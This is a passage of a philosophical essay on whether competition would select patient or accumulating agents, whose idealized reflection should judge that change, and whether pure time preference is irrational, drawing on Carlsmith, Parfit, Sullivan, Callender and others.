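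The planner also has to start spending at some point, and if the accumulator is still growing then, the planner's share begins to shrink. That may not matter to the planner if it has achieved what it wanted, but the accumulator will own whatever is left. Hanson allows that people may pursue their present values instead of trying to win, as long as they accept that tendencies like theirs will become rarer.

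Spending would be safer if rivals could no longer take advantage of it. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* lists three conditions that could make this so: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a military advantage for defenders so large that local authorities can ignore their competitors. Assadi does not think we can be confident that any of them will hold. He also points out that competition may change what the competitors value before they can stop competing. A planner that spends centuries rewarding the managers who accumulate fastest may find that its managers no longer want to spend.

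Moral limits can also be a handicap, because an agent that refuses to lie or steal, or that has to protect vulnerable humans, cannot copy every strategy. Carlsmith takes this worry seriously but accepts that an agent with bad values might have similar limits, in which case neither side would gain an advantage.

Carlsmith's hardest case is "locust-like" agents, which want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning most of a galaxy's resources lets its owner reach the next galaxy 1% sooner. A planner would hate to do this because it wants the resources. Two planners could agree not to race, but neither could make that agreement with a locust, which likes burning them. Carlsmith admits that it is slightly unfair to pick, from all possible value systems, the one that good values are worst at competing with. Real competition may never produce such an agent, but he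 expects pressure in that direction even among agents that are only partly like locusts.

Finally, making sure that successors keep the same values takes effort. If checking them slows the planner's annual growth by half a percentage point, a rival that skips the checks and starts with 1% of their combined wealth will own half of it after about 920 years. But a rival that accepts any successor will not win either, because some of its successors may stop accumulating. Assadi thinks that AI systems could preserve complicated values very accurately, because they can correct copying errors, need not age, and could return to an earlier version of themselves if their goals drifted. If doing so takes few resources, this objection is much weaker.

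Copying the winner is therefore most plausible for agents that value resources almost without limit, can wait a very long time and can trust their successors. It offers much less protection to the values of most people alive today, which include living well in the meantime.

### Telling the winners apart

If all three kinds of agent can borrow and lend at the bank's interest rate, they will all use that rate to compare payments at different dates, so their choices between such payments will not show which kind has been selected. They differ in what they do with the money afterwards.

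A better test would take away the reward for saving. It would give each agent a fund of 100 that earns no interest, can be spent only on well-being, and disappears after a hundred years. A time-neutral agent spends 1 a year. An agent with a ρ of 1% and an η of 1 spends about 1.57 in the first year and about 0.59 in the last. An accumulator has no use for the fund and will try to turn it into something that lasts.

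Other situations would separate them too:

| Situation | Time-neutral agent | Ordinary tastes, better self-control | Accumulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone removes the rules that lock up its savings | Keeps to its plan | Keeps to its plan if the control is its own; spends faster if it relied on the rules | Keeps accumulating |
| It can trade half its wealth for a large, lasting gain in well-being | Accepts if the gain is big enough | Accepts, more readily if the gain comes soon | Refuses |
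| Growth ends and its property is safe | Spends evenly over time | Spends somewhat more at first | Looks for new ways to grow |

Hanson's accumulators and Carlsmith's would also differ in their willingness to bargain. Hanson's want as many descendants as possible, so they have a reason to sign a treaty against wasting resources their descendants could use. They would refuse a permanent limit on the number of descendants, even in return for better lives. Carlsmith's enjoy burning resources, so they would refuse both the treaty and the limit.

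In a fierce competition, these situations may not arise until very late. While a planner waits for a safe time to spend, it looks just like an accumulator, and its successors may not know which of the two they are serving. Developers could run a version of the fund test on AI agents much earlier, with real resources and a real deadline, before giving any of them control of a fortune.

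## Whose reflection should judge the change?

Even if we knew which trait would win, we would not know whether the world would be better for it. The obvious judges all have a stake in the answer. Most people alive today prefer to have good things soon, and a future without that preference may seem cold to them. Time-neutral agents might look back on the same preference as a quirk of short-lived animals. If we only ask each side what it prefers, each will probably favor its own attitude to time.

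Either side could also be wrong by its own standards. Carlsmith imagines a man who wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. If he knew, he would stop caring about its happiness. Similarly, someone might welcome patient successors because she pictures wise grandparents, when the actual winners would be accumulators. Idealized reflection, with the facts right and enough time to think clearly, should remove such errors.

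### Three versions of the standard

**Full-information accounts** start from one person's desires. Richard Brandt asked which of them would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly confronts the relevant facts. Peter Railton imagined a fully informed version of the person and asked what it would want her to want in her actual situation. Her actual situation matters because a labourer's fully informed self might long to prove theorems, and that longing is a poor guide to how the labourer should live. Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), applied the idea to a group. He held that something is a value if and only if we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. He then asked who "we" are, which matters a great deal when the group itself is changing.

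**Reflective equilibrium**, John Rawls's term, is the state a person reaches by adjusting her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Suppose she thinks that she may choose a smaller treat today over a larger one later just because it comes sooner, that a child born in 2300 matters as much as one born now, and that the two cases are alike in every relevant way. These beliefs conflict, so she must revise at least one to reach reflective equilibrium, but Rawls's method doesn't specify which.

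**Coherent extrapolated volition** is a proposed goal for a superintelligent AI. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that the AI work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further together. The AI would act on these wishes only where they agree. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of people who all want to survive but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then protect their lives and let them choose their own toppings. If people still disagreed about impatience after reflection, the AI might leave that to them too.

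### May a judge simply prefer the present?

A woman who has heard every fact and argument might still prefer a pleasure this year to a slightly larger one next year merely because it comes sooner. *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (MacIntosh, 2001) contrasts two philosophers who would disagree about whether she may judge by that preference or must defend it first. David Hume thought that a person's desires determine what it is rational for her to do, and desires can vary between people and over time. Thomas Nagel thought that impersonal, timeless reasons determine it, which rules out a preference that depends only on her position in time.

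The older tradition supports Nagel's side. The psychologist George Ainslie writes that from Socrates until the nineteenth century, the standard of rational choice was the value of an outcome regardless of delay. Later writers mostly accepted discounting, within limits.

Hume's answer can seem too permissive. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical chapter on Brandt's theory, describes a 20-year-old who knows that fear of lung cancer will be overwhelming at 60, but finds 60 too far away to worry about. If facts and logic would not extinguish this person's desire to smoke, the desire passes Brandt's test, though most people would still think that something had gone wrong.

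But demanding a reason would settle the matter in advance. If the woman defended her pure time preference by citing anything other than lateness, such as the risk of dying first, she would be defending something else. A time-neutral agent might also struggle to justify counting all moments equally without appealing to a principle it already accepts. It seems fairer to let both start with their existing attitudes and to require both to face the arguments against them.

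### Present people, their successors, or both

Arbital argues for extrapolating the wishes only of people who are alive when the AI is built. They form a simple group, and nobody living has to be left out. If they would, on reflection, want to give weight to animals, the dead or their own descendants, their extrapolated wishes will include that.

If the living judge the change, they may preserve their own blind spots. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who program a superintelligence to pursue glorious deaths in battle, and *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* makes the same point with Romans who fix their morals forever. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should "have a veto over the future", and imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Even the abolitionists, though glad to see slavery gone, would mostly recoil from interracial marriage.

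These examples persuade us partly because we are sure the later values are better. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the research group Forethought, warns that we would probably have thought so however history had gone, since the same history shaped our values. The abolitionists in the example also react at first sight. Some might think differently after getting to know the families that disgusted them, and an idealized judge would have had that chance.

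Reflective people today might not insist on successors like themselves either. Carlsmith notes that our values include tolerance and pluralism toward values unlike ours. Someone can love the pull of immediate pleasure and still think that a world of people who never feel it could be good.

One reason to let the successors judge is that they will live in the new world and know what a time-neutral life is like. But who they are depends on the process they would be judging. If they voted in proportion to their wealth, the best savers would win, and if each had one vote, the result might depend on who made the most copies of themselves.

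Arbital describes a safeguard for the case where most of humanity turns out to be selfish. The AI would base a plan on everyone's extrapolated wishes, and use its builders' extrapolated wishes only to accept or reject that plan. The builders' extrapolated selves would not have to prefer the plan, only to find it not too horrible to allow. Successors could likewise design their own world, subject to a narrow veto by the living. Even a narrow veto might worry Hanson, who expects ordinary people to neglect the future.

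Yudkowsky at first suggested a similar asymmetry, in which preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. Our very distant future selves could then warn us against a mistake more easily than they could order us to do something we can't understand.

These are sensible rules for deciding what to permit, but someone could decline to veto a change and still think it was for the worse.

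### Agents that approve of themselves

An agent's values can easily pass a test that relies on the agent's own reflection. Carlsmith points out that whoever brainwashed him into wanting only paperclips could probably also make him regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. An accumulator that reflected for a million years might sincerely conclude that accumulating was the right thing to do.

Selection makes the problem worse by shrinking the share of wealth held by agents that change their minds. Suppose half of all patient agents decide after reflection to spend more of their wealth, which then grows one percentage point a year more slowly than everyone else's. After 500 years, the other half own more than 99% of the wealth. A poll weighted by wealth would show almost unanimous support for saving, even though the agents had split evenly after reflection.

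The successors' approval is therefore very weak evidence that the change was an improvement. Suppose they would approve of themselves 99% of the time if it was an improvement and 98% if it was a loss. Their approval would then raise the odds of an improvement by only about 1%, while their regret would halve those odds. A verdict that goes against the judge's own nature therefore deserves much more attention, though it is rare.

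People today are biased in their own favour too. But they disagree about impatience, and many wish they had less of it, so their reflection could more easily support or oppose the change.

### Judges who discount what they are judging

A judge with a ρ of 3% gives well-being 500 years from now less than one two-millionth of the weight she gives well-being today. She would refuse to give up one unit now to prevent the loss of two million units then. If we ask her what she would sacrifice for a better distant future, we will learn almost nothing about which future is better, because her answer will mostly reflect her impatience.

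A time-neutral judge has the opposite problem. It would give up all enjoyment for a century in return for a gain one thousandth as large in each of the next million years. If the future is long enough, almost any loss to people alive now will look trivial to such a judge.

Both problems shrink if the judge compares two futures that start on the same date and require no sacrifice in the present. With a constant ρ, delaying both by 500 years multiplies their values by the same tiny factor, so their ranking doesn't change. Her impatience could still change the ranking if one future had its good years earlier, so the good years should also come at the same time in both.

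### Starting points, order and unfamiliar minds

Two people who reflect carefully may still reach different conclusions because they began differently or had the same experiences in a different order. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about it may regard it as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it she will think it opened her eyes. A fully informed version of her might or might not have read the novel, and it is hard to say which version is ideal without already favouring one of the two verdicts.

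Patience could depend on the order of someone's experiences in the same way. A year spent studying the lives of distant descendants might make her nearly time-neutral, and a year of intense pleasures might make her more attached to the present. Whichever came first might affect how she responded to the other.

The difficulty remains even if the change is gradual and each slightly altered self approves the next. Thirty steps of a tenth of a percentage point take ρ from 3% to zero, and a person might approve every step even though they would have rejected zero at the start. Selection can also work in small steps, so a society that never objected along the way hasn't necessarily endorsed the result.

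Very thorough reflection could also produce a judge too unlike us to trust. Carlsmith describes a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who prefers intricate patterns of light among tiny mirrors to a field of happy puppies and cannot explain why in terms Carlsmith understands. According to Norlin's (1995) review of Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati argues that something is good for a person only if it connects with what she cares about. It is unclear whether the galaxy-sized mind's advice meets that condition.

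Sobel concludes in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the full-information approach is unworkable. Patience illustrates one difficulty with the approach. An ideal judge should know from the inside both how it feels to want something now and how it feels not to care whether it comes now or later. Nobody can feel both at once, and if she tried them in turn, she would have only a memory of the first while experiencing the second.

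Carlsmith's conclusion is milder. His possible ideal selves may disagree about a lot, but hardly any of them would want to spend their resources on eating bricks, so doing that really would be a mistake for him. Where they disagree, he thinks a person eventually has to choose, because there may be no answer to discover. Someone judging patience would therefore look for verdicts that hold up across many reasonable ways of reflecting.

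### Does a value's origin count against it?

Each side may try to discredit the other's values by explaining where they came from. Our impatience may come from ancestors who risked dying before they could have later offspring. Our successors' patience would come from a competition that took wealth from agents who spent more.

Neither explanation shows that a value is mistaken. Yudkowsky observes that everything people say about morality has a physical cause, and that this does not devalue what they say. Natural selection surely explains much of parents' love for their children, and few parents value that love less because of it.

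A value's origin discredits it only if the process that produced the value would have done so whether or not it was correct. We mostly trust our eyes even though they evolved, because animals that badly misjudged distances tended to die. Markets can favor accurate beliefs in the same way, since traders in Blume and Easley's models often lose wealth by misjudging the odds.

No such check applies to attitudes to time. Even if time neutrality were correct, selection would go past it and favour a ρ below zero. The fact that patient agents won would therefore be no evidence that patience is the right attitude.

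A similar premise is plausible for human impatience. The discount rate that natural selection favours depends on mortality and population growth, which have no obvious connection with how much a later pleasure is worth. But the historical part of the argument is weaker. People can invent an evolutionary story for almost any attitude, and mortality among hunter-gatherers seems too low to explain the discount rates measured in experiments.

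If both arguments succeed, they cancel two pieces of evidence and leave the question open. They don't affect a case for time neutrality that rests on reasons. Ramsey condemned pure time preference in 1928, and no market had selected him for patience. Even if future agents would hold the same view for bad reasons, that wouldn't show that his reasons were bad.

The further premise also assumes that there is a correct attitude, which selection might fail to produce. Someone who thinks that values depend on what we would endorse on reflection will instead ask how people react when they learn where their attitude came from. Carlsmith gives the example of Betty, who would drop her passion for a cause if she realised that she had taken it up to impress a friend. People who learn that their love of the present comes from their ancestors' short lives might drop it too, or they might be untroubled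 and keep it. On this view, the origin discredits that love only for people who would reject it once they knew.

### Would the judges end up agreeing?

The choice of judge would matter much less if everyone who reflected well reached the same conclusion. But Forethought thinks it unlikely that most people with power, under reasonably good conditions, would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it.

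People today agree that health and wealth are good, but Forethought notes that these help with almost any goal. The agreement may break down once technology lets people pursue their final goals directly, just as two walkers who leave the same spot are close together after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles. AI advisers could remove many errors of fact and logic, but people might choose different advisers or ignore their advice.

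Forethought's main argument is that if there are objective moral truths, they may seem so alien that people who learn them don't want to act on them, and if there are none, reflection leaves too much open. The open questions include what well-being is, how to trade one good against another, and how far to stray from one's starting views.

Selection for patience would not solve the problem. Forethought accepts that savers who don't discount the future could come to dominate, and that altruists may be common among them. But such savers could also be selfish or follow a misguided ideology, and the most important decisions may come before they dominate. Forethought adds that discounting the future might be right.

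Forethought also doubts that humans would, on reflection, converge with one another but not with AIs or aliens, which would be the best reason for making present humans the only judges. It finds it more likely that there would be hardly any convergence, even among humans, or that many kinds of mind would broadly converge. In the first case "human reflection" would not be a single judge, and in the second it would matter much less whom we asked.

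This pessimism is about agreement on nearly everything an excellent future would require, and judging one trait requires less agreement than that. Two people with different theories of happiness could still agree that something would be missing if nobody ever again felt drawn to a pleasure within reach, though they might find it much harder to agree on how much the loss mattered.

Judges who never agreed could still bargain. Suppose two groups are dividing a fixed yearly income for the next thousand years, and both think that twice as much is twice as good. One has a ρ of 3% and the other is time-neutral. If they split the income equally every year, each gets half the value it would get from having all the income. If the impatient group instead takes everything for the first century and the time-neutral group takes everything afterwards, the impatient group gets 95% of that maximum and the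 time-neutral group gets 90%.

Forethought suggests that trades might put agents who don't discount in control of the future much faster than saving would. In its example, they control everything after a hundred years, with the impatient agents' full consent. Impatient people might therefore get nearly all they want and leave behind a world with no impatience in it. They would have reason to regret the bargain only if, besides wanting early pleasures for themselves, they cared whether later people would enjoy the present as they did.

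### The test

The judges should be people alive today who start from many different views, because their verdict is less predictable than the successors' and they can still act on it. They should know the relevant facts, including where both attitudes to time came from, have heard the best arguments on each side, and have imagined both kinds of life as fully as they can. They should consider the reasons and descriptions that time-neutral agents give, but give very little weight to those agents' approval of themselves.

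The judges compare two futures that start on the same date, are equally rich, and have their good years at the same times. People keep a mild preference for the present in one future, while everyone in the other is time-neutral. Accumulators need a separate comparison, because an agent that doesn't care about well-being differs from us in much more than patience.

The change corrects a mistake if most starting points and most orders of reflection lead the judges to reject their own impatience. It is a loss if they still value something that the time-neutral future lacks. Both could be true, for example if they reject impatience as a guide to planning but still value how it makes them feel about a pleasure close at hand. If their verdict depends on the order of the arguments, reflection has not settled the matter, and people will have to decide for themselves what to keep.

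## Is impatience a mistake that selection would correct?

Philosophers mostly think it irrational to care less about a part of your own life because it is further away in time. Economists mostly accept such impatience if the discount rate is constant. Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, argues that most of this conflict is only apparent. Philosophers usually object to giving up a larger good for a smaller one that comes sooner, while economists object to making plans and then abandoning them. A person can do either without the other, so reflective judges might reject one kind of impatience and keep the other.

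### Equal concern for every part of a life

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that a person should care as much about how she will feel in a year as about how she will feel in a minute, provided she could predict both equally well. *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* (Scheffler, 2021) quotes a passage in which Rawls agrees. Rawls allows a person to favour a nearer good because it is more certain, or because her capacity to enjoy it will change. He objects only to choosing a smaller good over a larger one simply because it comes sooner.

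The philosopher Meghan Sullivan developed this into an explicit argument in her 2018 book *Time Biases*. Timmerman (2020), in *Review of Time Biases*, sets out its premises, which are roughly these:

1. A prudent person's preferences do not respond to arbitrary differences.
2. How far an event is from the present is an arbitrary difference.
3. A near-biased person's preferences respond to that difference.
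4. So near-biased preferences are irrational.

Campbell (2019) explains in *Time Biases*, a review of the book, that a difference is arbitrary in this sense if it gives a person no prudential reason to prefer one thing to another. Sullivan thinks the same principle explains why it is irrational to value an object more merely because you have owned it for a while.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Someone who prefers nearer pleasures presumably thinks that nearness is a reason to prefer them, so she will want an argument before she agrees that it isn't. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit gives what he considers by far the best one, which is that a pain will not hurt less when it comes just because it is further in the future.

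Sullivan also argues that a rational person wants her life from now on to go as well as possible. Someone who prefers a three-hour colonoscopy in eighteen months to a two-hour one today is choosing an extra hour of discomfort. Parfit imagines a man, Proximus, who makes such choices knowingly, thinks clearly and doesn't want to change. Proximus could reply that "as well as possible" already counts every year equally, which he refuses to do. Sullivan's argument is more likely to persuade people who want their whole future to go well and discover that their impatience makes it worse.

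A defender of impatience might appeal instead to how much people change. Sullivan answers with the case of Jonathan, a stressed lawyer who becomes calm and quiet on a meditation retreat. She thinks that before he leaves, the coming change gives him no reason to care less about himself during the retreat. Campbell replies that Jonathan may have had a calm side all along. If the retreat erased his present goals and intentions, caring less about the man who came out of it might not seem irrational. Even then, the reason to discount would be the change in him, not the delay.

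### Why broken plans count against present bias

Economists' main complaint is that some impatient people defeat their own plans. Suppose a person with present bias counts everything after today at 0.88 of its value and owns a claim to 100 in five years. She will pay 1 to exchange it for 110 in six years. When the five years are up, she wants the 100 immediately and pays another 1 to change back, so she has spent 2 to end up with what she already had.

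The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that only a constant discount rate rules out such reversals. Callender points out in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* that someone who discounts at a constant rate may still care about little beyond the present. Such a person could plan to spend their whole fortune in a weekend and carry out the plan. The objection from broken plans therefore gives no reason to prefer a ρ of zero to a ρ of 3%, or even 50%.

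Callender illustrates the difference with someone who hates cleaning gutters and gives a chore *d* days away a weight of 1/(1 + *d*). She minds doing it today twice as much as doing it tomorrow, but sees almost no difference between doing it 365 and 366 days from now, since the ratio of those weights is only 1.003. But when day 365 arrives, she will again mind doing it that day twice as much as doing it the day after.

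Even changing one's mind in this way may not be irrational. Callender notes that someone who does so may never meet anyone who knows when she will change her mind and can profit from it. People also have good reasons to abandon plans when their tastes or circumstances change. In a study in rural Nigeria, Wendy Janssens and colleagues asked people to choose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones, then repeated the offers later. About 43% chose inconsistently over time, but only about half of these people also showed, within a single session, the pattern that experimenters usually take as a sign of future reversals. Many of the others were short of cash after an unexpected fall in income, which is a sensible reason to want money sooner.

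So the danger of exploitation is a rather weak reason to reject present bias. People's own regret is a better one. Hume wrote of his attraction to nearby goods, "this natural infirmity I may very much regret". Someone with present bias favours waiting when she looks at the choice from a distance, and often wishes afterwards that she had waited. If she reflected away from the temptation, she would usually endorse her plan to wait.

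Steady impatience can lead to regret too. Callender imagines someone waking on Monday among empty bottles and unpaid bills, after a weekend in which all her choices were consistent with her discount rate. She regrets the weekend partly because its pleasures seem worth little to her now that they are over. Whether that regret shows she made a mistake depends on whether it is reasonable to care less about a pleasure once it is past.

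Callender (2023) has also tried to connect the philosophers' ideal with the economists'. *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* derives a constant rate from two premises suggested by time neutrality, which here means roughly that it shouldn't matter when in her life a person makes the choice. But Sidgwick and Rawls wanted a rate of zero, so they would reject a constant rate above zero as a compromise. Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, says that using them to support a constant rate is like supporting a flat tax by quoting an anarchist who opposes all taxes.

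### Relief that a pain is over

Parfit's best-known challenge to neutrality concerns the past. A patient wakes in hospital with no memory of the previous day. Either he had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday, or he will have one hour of it later today. Most people in his place would hope they had already had the ten hours, even though their lives would then contain nine more hours of pain.

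If this preference is reasonable, timing can matter in itself. Anyone who condemns Proximus then has to explain why it matters whether a pain is past or future, but not whether it comes this year or next.

One explanation for why we care more about the future than the past is that we cannot change the past, so there is no point in worrying about it. Parfit gives the counterexample of a prisoner who knows he will be tortured this afternoon and can do nothing to prevent it, but still dreads it and will be greatly relieved when it is over. A defender could reply that our attitudes don't adjust to every case, and that caring more about the future is useful in most of them. But caring more about the near future is useful too, since we have less time to do anything about it.

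Another explanation is that near bias makes us act against our own interests, whereas caring less about the past doesn't, because no one can choose a worse past. Parfit thinks this doesn't make near bias irrational. Grief is bad for us too, but that doesn't show that we have no reason to grieve. He also thinks our indifference to past pleasures harms us. He imagines a man called Timeless, who enjoys looking back as much as looking forward. As Timeless grew old, he would have less to look forward to but more to look back on, so he would find ageing and death easier to accept.

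Sullivan responds by condemning both attitudes. She argues that you may choose an option you will never regret over one you know you will regret. Suppose you can have two cookies at three o'clock or one at five, and you don't care about past pleasures. If you choose the two, by four o'clock you will wish you still had one to come. Choosing the single cookie avoids that regret, so her principle permits it. This seems absurd, and she blames the indifference to past pleasures.

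Timmerman suspects that the principle is at fault. Suppose one option brings 11 units of good and one unit of pain, and you would regret choosing it only while the pain lasted. A second option brings 5 units of good, no pain and no regret. The principle permits you to choose the second option, although the first is clearly better. Since this example doesn't depend on indifference to the past, Timmerman's view seems more plausible.

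Campbell finds a further tension in Sullivan's position. If the patient wants his life from now on to go as well as possible, he should hope that he has already had the ten hours, but if the difference between past and future is arbitrary, he should hope for the single hour still to come. Campbell suggests that Sullivan should say instead that a rational person wants her life as a whole to go well. This removes the tension but assumes much of what Proximus disputes.

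Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, argues that we can call a preference rational or irrational only if the person could, in principle, imagine both options well enough to compare their value. For pleasures and pains, this means imagining them from the inside, with every relevant fact included. Phillips concludes that no preference for pains to be past meets these conditions. The patient's relief would then be neither rational nor irrational, and a critic could condemn near bias without condemning the relief.

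*Against a Normative Asymmetry between Near- and Future-bias* reports two studies suggesting that near-bias and future-bias share part of their psychological explanation, which is some evidence against treating them so differently. This doesn't prove that they are equally reasonable, but it gives anyone who accepts one and rejects the other more reason to explain the difference.

Parfit's comparison gives us good reason to doubt that timing can never matter, but no reason to prefer a smaller pleasure tonight to a larger one next year. Reflective people might also treat the two attitudes differently even if they have no principle that separates them. Many wish they were less tempted by what is near, while few wish they were less relieved when a pain ends. We also can't assume that they would find complete neutrality obvious. Sidgwick thought it was part of the common idea of rationality, but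 Scheffler thinks he was almost certainly mistaken, because most of us have robust preferences that conflict with it.

### Can anyone isolate a preference for nearness?

Callender's more basic objection to the case for neutrality is that other things always change as time passes. We age, our capacities change and we eventually die, and each of these can be a good reason to want something sooner. To isolate a preference for nearness alone, we would have to imagine people who do not age and do not know that life is finite. Callender doubts that a verdict about people so unlike us tells us much about how we should choose.

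Greene replies that the case for neutrality does not depend on anyone having a preference based on nearness alone, only on nearness being one of the grounds. Suppose you choose a fish and chip shop partly because it is cheap and partly because it is more likely to give you food poisoning. If the risk of food poisoning is a bad reason to choose the shop, the low price doesn't make it a better one.

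For example, suppose someone chooses 100 units of enjoyment today over 110 next year. She thinks there is a 5% chance that she will miss the later enjoyment, so its expected value is 104.5. If she has no other reason to hurry, she must be discounting the later enjoyment by at least 4.5 units just because it is later. Risk explains part of her preference, but we can still ask whether this further discount is reasonable.

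I think Greene is right about the logic, though Callender's point still matters for measurement. Greene accepts that nobody has yet proved how much nearness influences real choices. Callender's difficulty would be smaller for agents that did not age and faced a known risk of destruction. They would be much more like the people in the remote example, so it would be easier to tell whether they cared about nearness itself.

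Some philosophers defend a weaker permission to favour the near, which applies only when the options are otherwise equal. If you could go to the opera this month or next, and everything else is equal, it seems harmless to choose this month. This permission doesn't cover Proximus, who gives up something he would enjoy more, or an agent with a ρ of 3%, who does the same.

Greene thinks the dispute depends on whether we may criticise what people want, or only whether their wants are consistent. Early economists such as William Stanley Jevons criticised impatience directly. Their successors stopped judging what people want, and Greene suspects that they condemned inconsistency partly because they could no longer condemn impatience itself. If we may never criticise what people want, Greene thinks we should also tolerate inconsistent discounting. If we may criticise it, preferring a worse life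 for an arbitrary reason seems an obvious place to start. Greene's one reservation is that agents who live forever may need a very slight near bias to avoid postponing enjoyment endlessly.

Judges who rely on idealized reflection can avoid part of this dispute because they do not have to prove that Proximus is irrational. They only have to ask whether they would keep his attitude themselves after hearing the arguments, and some probably would.

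### When somebody else pays

The best argument for neutrality within a life also applies between lives. As Parfit points out, a pain hurts no less because it comes later or because somebody else feels it. A selfish person who uses this argument against Proximus therefore has to explain why it doesn't apply to selfishness. If selection favors patient but selfish savers, it will correct at most one of the two mistakes the argument identifies.

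Ramsey was asking how much a whole nation should save when he called discounting "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weakness of imagination. Someone who favors early pleasure within their own life also bears the later consequences, but across generations those consequences fall on other people, who had no say. At a ρ of 3%, one person's suffering today counts for as much as equal suffering by about 370 people 200 years from now.

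The usual reply is that we may care more about people who are closer to us. This can justify some discounting, but probably not at a constant rate. Suppose a woman gives herself a weight of 1, her children 1/2, her grandchildren 1/4, and so on, but never gives anyone less than the 1/100 she gives strangers. With generations of 29 years, her concern falls by about 2.4% a year at first, then stops falling after about 190 years. She therefore cares as much about people 400 years from now as about people 200 years from now. With a constant ρ of 3%, she would give the later group about 1/370 of the weight she gives the earlier one.

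Her partiality also applies to people alive today. She gives a stranger on another continent the same weight as a stranger born in 2400, so she discounts for lack of personal closeness, not for time. Judges could therefore accept her special concern for her family and still agree with Ramsey that time alone is no reason to discount.

Impatience about one's own life can even make someone more generous. In *Time Bias and Altruism*, Sung (2023) considers a person who cares less about her distant future and has decent concern for strangers. If her ρ is 3% and she gives strangers a quarter of the weight she gives herself, she will care more about a stranger's well-being today than about her own in 47 years or more. Sung concludes that she ought to give away some of what she would otherwise save for old age. A time-neutral person with the same concern for strangers would care more about her own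 well-being at any age than about a stranger's today, so replacing the impatient person with a patient saver could leave strangers worse off.

If near bias disappeared when people chose for others, this would suggest it comes from their own position in time, not from a general view about when good things should happen. Sullivan's explanation of time bias predicts something like this. She thinks our emotions evolved to focus on what we could control, and we usually have more control over our own near future than over anyone else's.

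The experiments that Sung describes compared past with future experiences, not near with distant ones, so they do not settle the matter. Eugene Caruso and colleagues found that most participants were neutral about when an unidentified person had an experience. Greene and others found that most participants wanted another person's pains to be in the past and pleasures to be in the future. They suggest that reading a detailed biography led participants to adopt that person's point of view.

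The philosopher Caspar Hare had expected something similar. He thought that parents would be relieved to learn that their daughter's long operation was over if she was lying in front of them, but would prefer her to have a shorter one still to come if she was far away. Hare thinks the parents should side with the daughter's own preference in both cases, and Sung extends this to near bias. But the daughter's preferences will change, so a parent who lets her put off a dental treatment may please her today without helping her next year. Vividly imagining her present feelings is a good way to understand them, but a judge would have to imagine her later feelings just as vividly.

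### Impatience or poor foresight?

So far the impatient person has known what she was giving up. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show that someone who cares equally about every year can look impatient just because she cannot see the future clearly. She estimates how good a reward will be by imagining it, and the further away it is, the less reliable her imagination becomes. Knowing this, she moves her estimate toward the average for rewards of that kind:

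estimate = μ + D(t)(s − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + v(t)/σ²)

Here s is the value she imagines, μ is the average value of such rewards and σ² is their variance. The term v(t) is the variance of her errors about a reward t years away. If v(t) grows in proportion to t, D(t) becomes 1/(1 + αt), where α measures how quickly her errors grow relative to σ². If μ is zero, her average estimate is the true value multiplied by D(t), just as if she were discounting.

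Suppose α is 0.12. She typically values 110 next year at about 98, so she takes 100 now. But she values 100 in five years at 62.5 and 110 in six years at about 64, so she prefers to wait for the 110. Her choices look like present bias, although her ρ is zero.

A person who knows she has present bias might pay to lock up her savings. The agent in Gabaix and Laibson's model would not, because she expects her later self to have better information. Gabaix and Laibson point out that people rarely pay for such restrictions in real markets. This is consistent with their model, but also with people having present bias without realising it.

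Poor foresight can make a future reward look better than it is. A reward that is better than nothing but worse than average will seem more attractive the further away it is. For example, someone who usually enjoys holidays may overestimate how much she will enjoy a mediocre one next summer. Better information would then make her less willing to wait for it.

The model predicts that people who think longer about a choice will usually discount less. Gabaix and Laibson describe an experiment by Alex Imas, Michael Kuhn and Vera Mironova, in which people divided a task requiring effort between the present and a later date. Those given an hour to think first chose more patiently than those who decided straight away, by 16 percentage points on the researchers' measure of discounting. The wait had little effect on their decisions about other things, which suggests that they had thought about this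 task and not simply calmed down. With the enforced wait, people who were better at processing information were also relatively more patient.

Other findings also support the model. Monkeys that chose between rewards in an abstract computer task behaved as if they discounted by 10% per second, but showed very little discounting when the same choice resembled foraging. Teaching older workers about the benefits of delaying their US Social Security claims raised the share still working a year afterwards by four percentage points. People also discount more while doing a mentally demanding task, but this is weaker evidence for the model because mental effort could weaken self-control as well as foresight.

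None of these studies shows how much discounting would remain after ideal reflection. In the basic model none would remain, but only because Gabaix and Laibson assume that the agent is perfectly patient. They acknowledge that real people may combine poor foresight with true time preference. For example, someone with a ρ of 1% and an α of 0.10 would appear to discount by about 11% over one year. Perfect foresight would leave only the 1%.

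An experimenter would find it very hard to distinguish her from someone whose ρ was zero. If both foresaw the future equally well, selection could still separate them, but it would take centuries. An hour of extra thought also falls far short of idealized reflection. Longer thought might even strengthen someone's attachment to the present, for instance by making her more aware that she will die.

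### What would reflection reject?

People would be most likely to reject impatience that comes from poor foresight. Even Proximus has no reason to defend it, because he wants to know what he is giving up. People would probably reject present bias next, since many already regret it and make plans to resist it. Discounting other people's well-being merely because they live later also looks hard to defend, although people might keep some special concern for family and friends.

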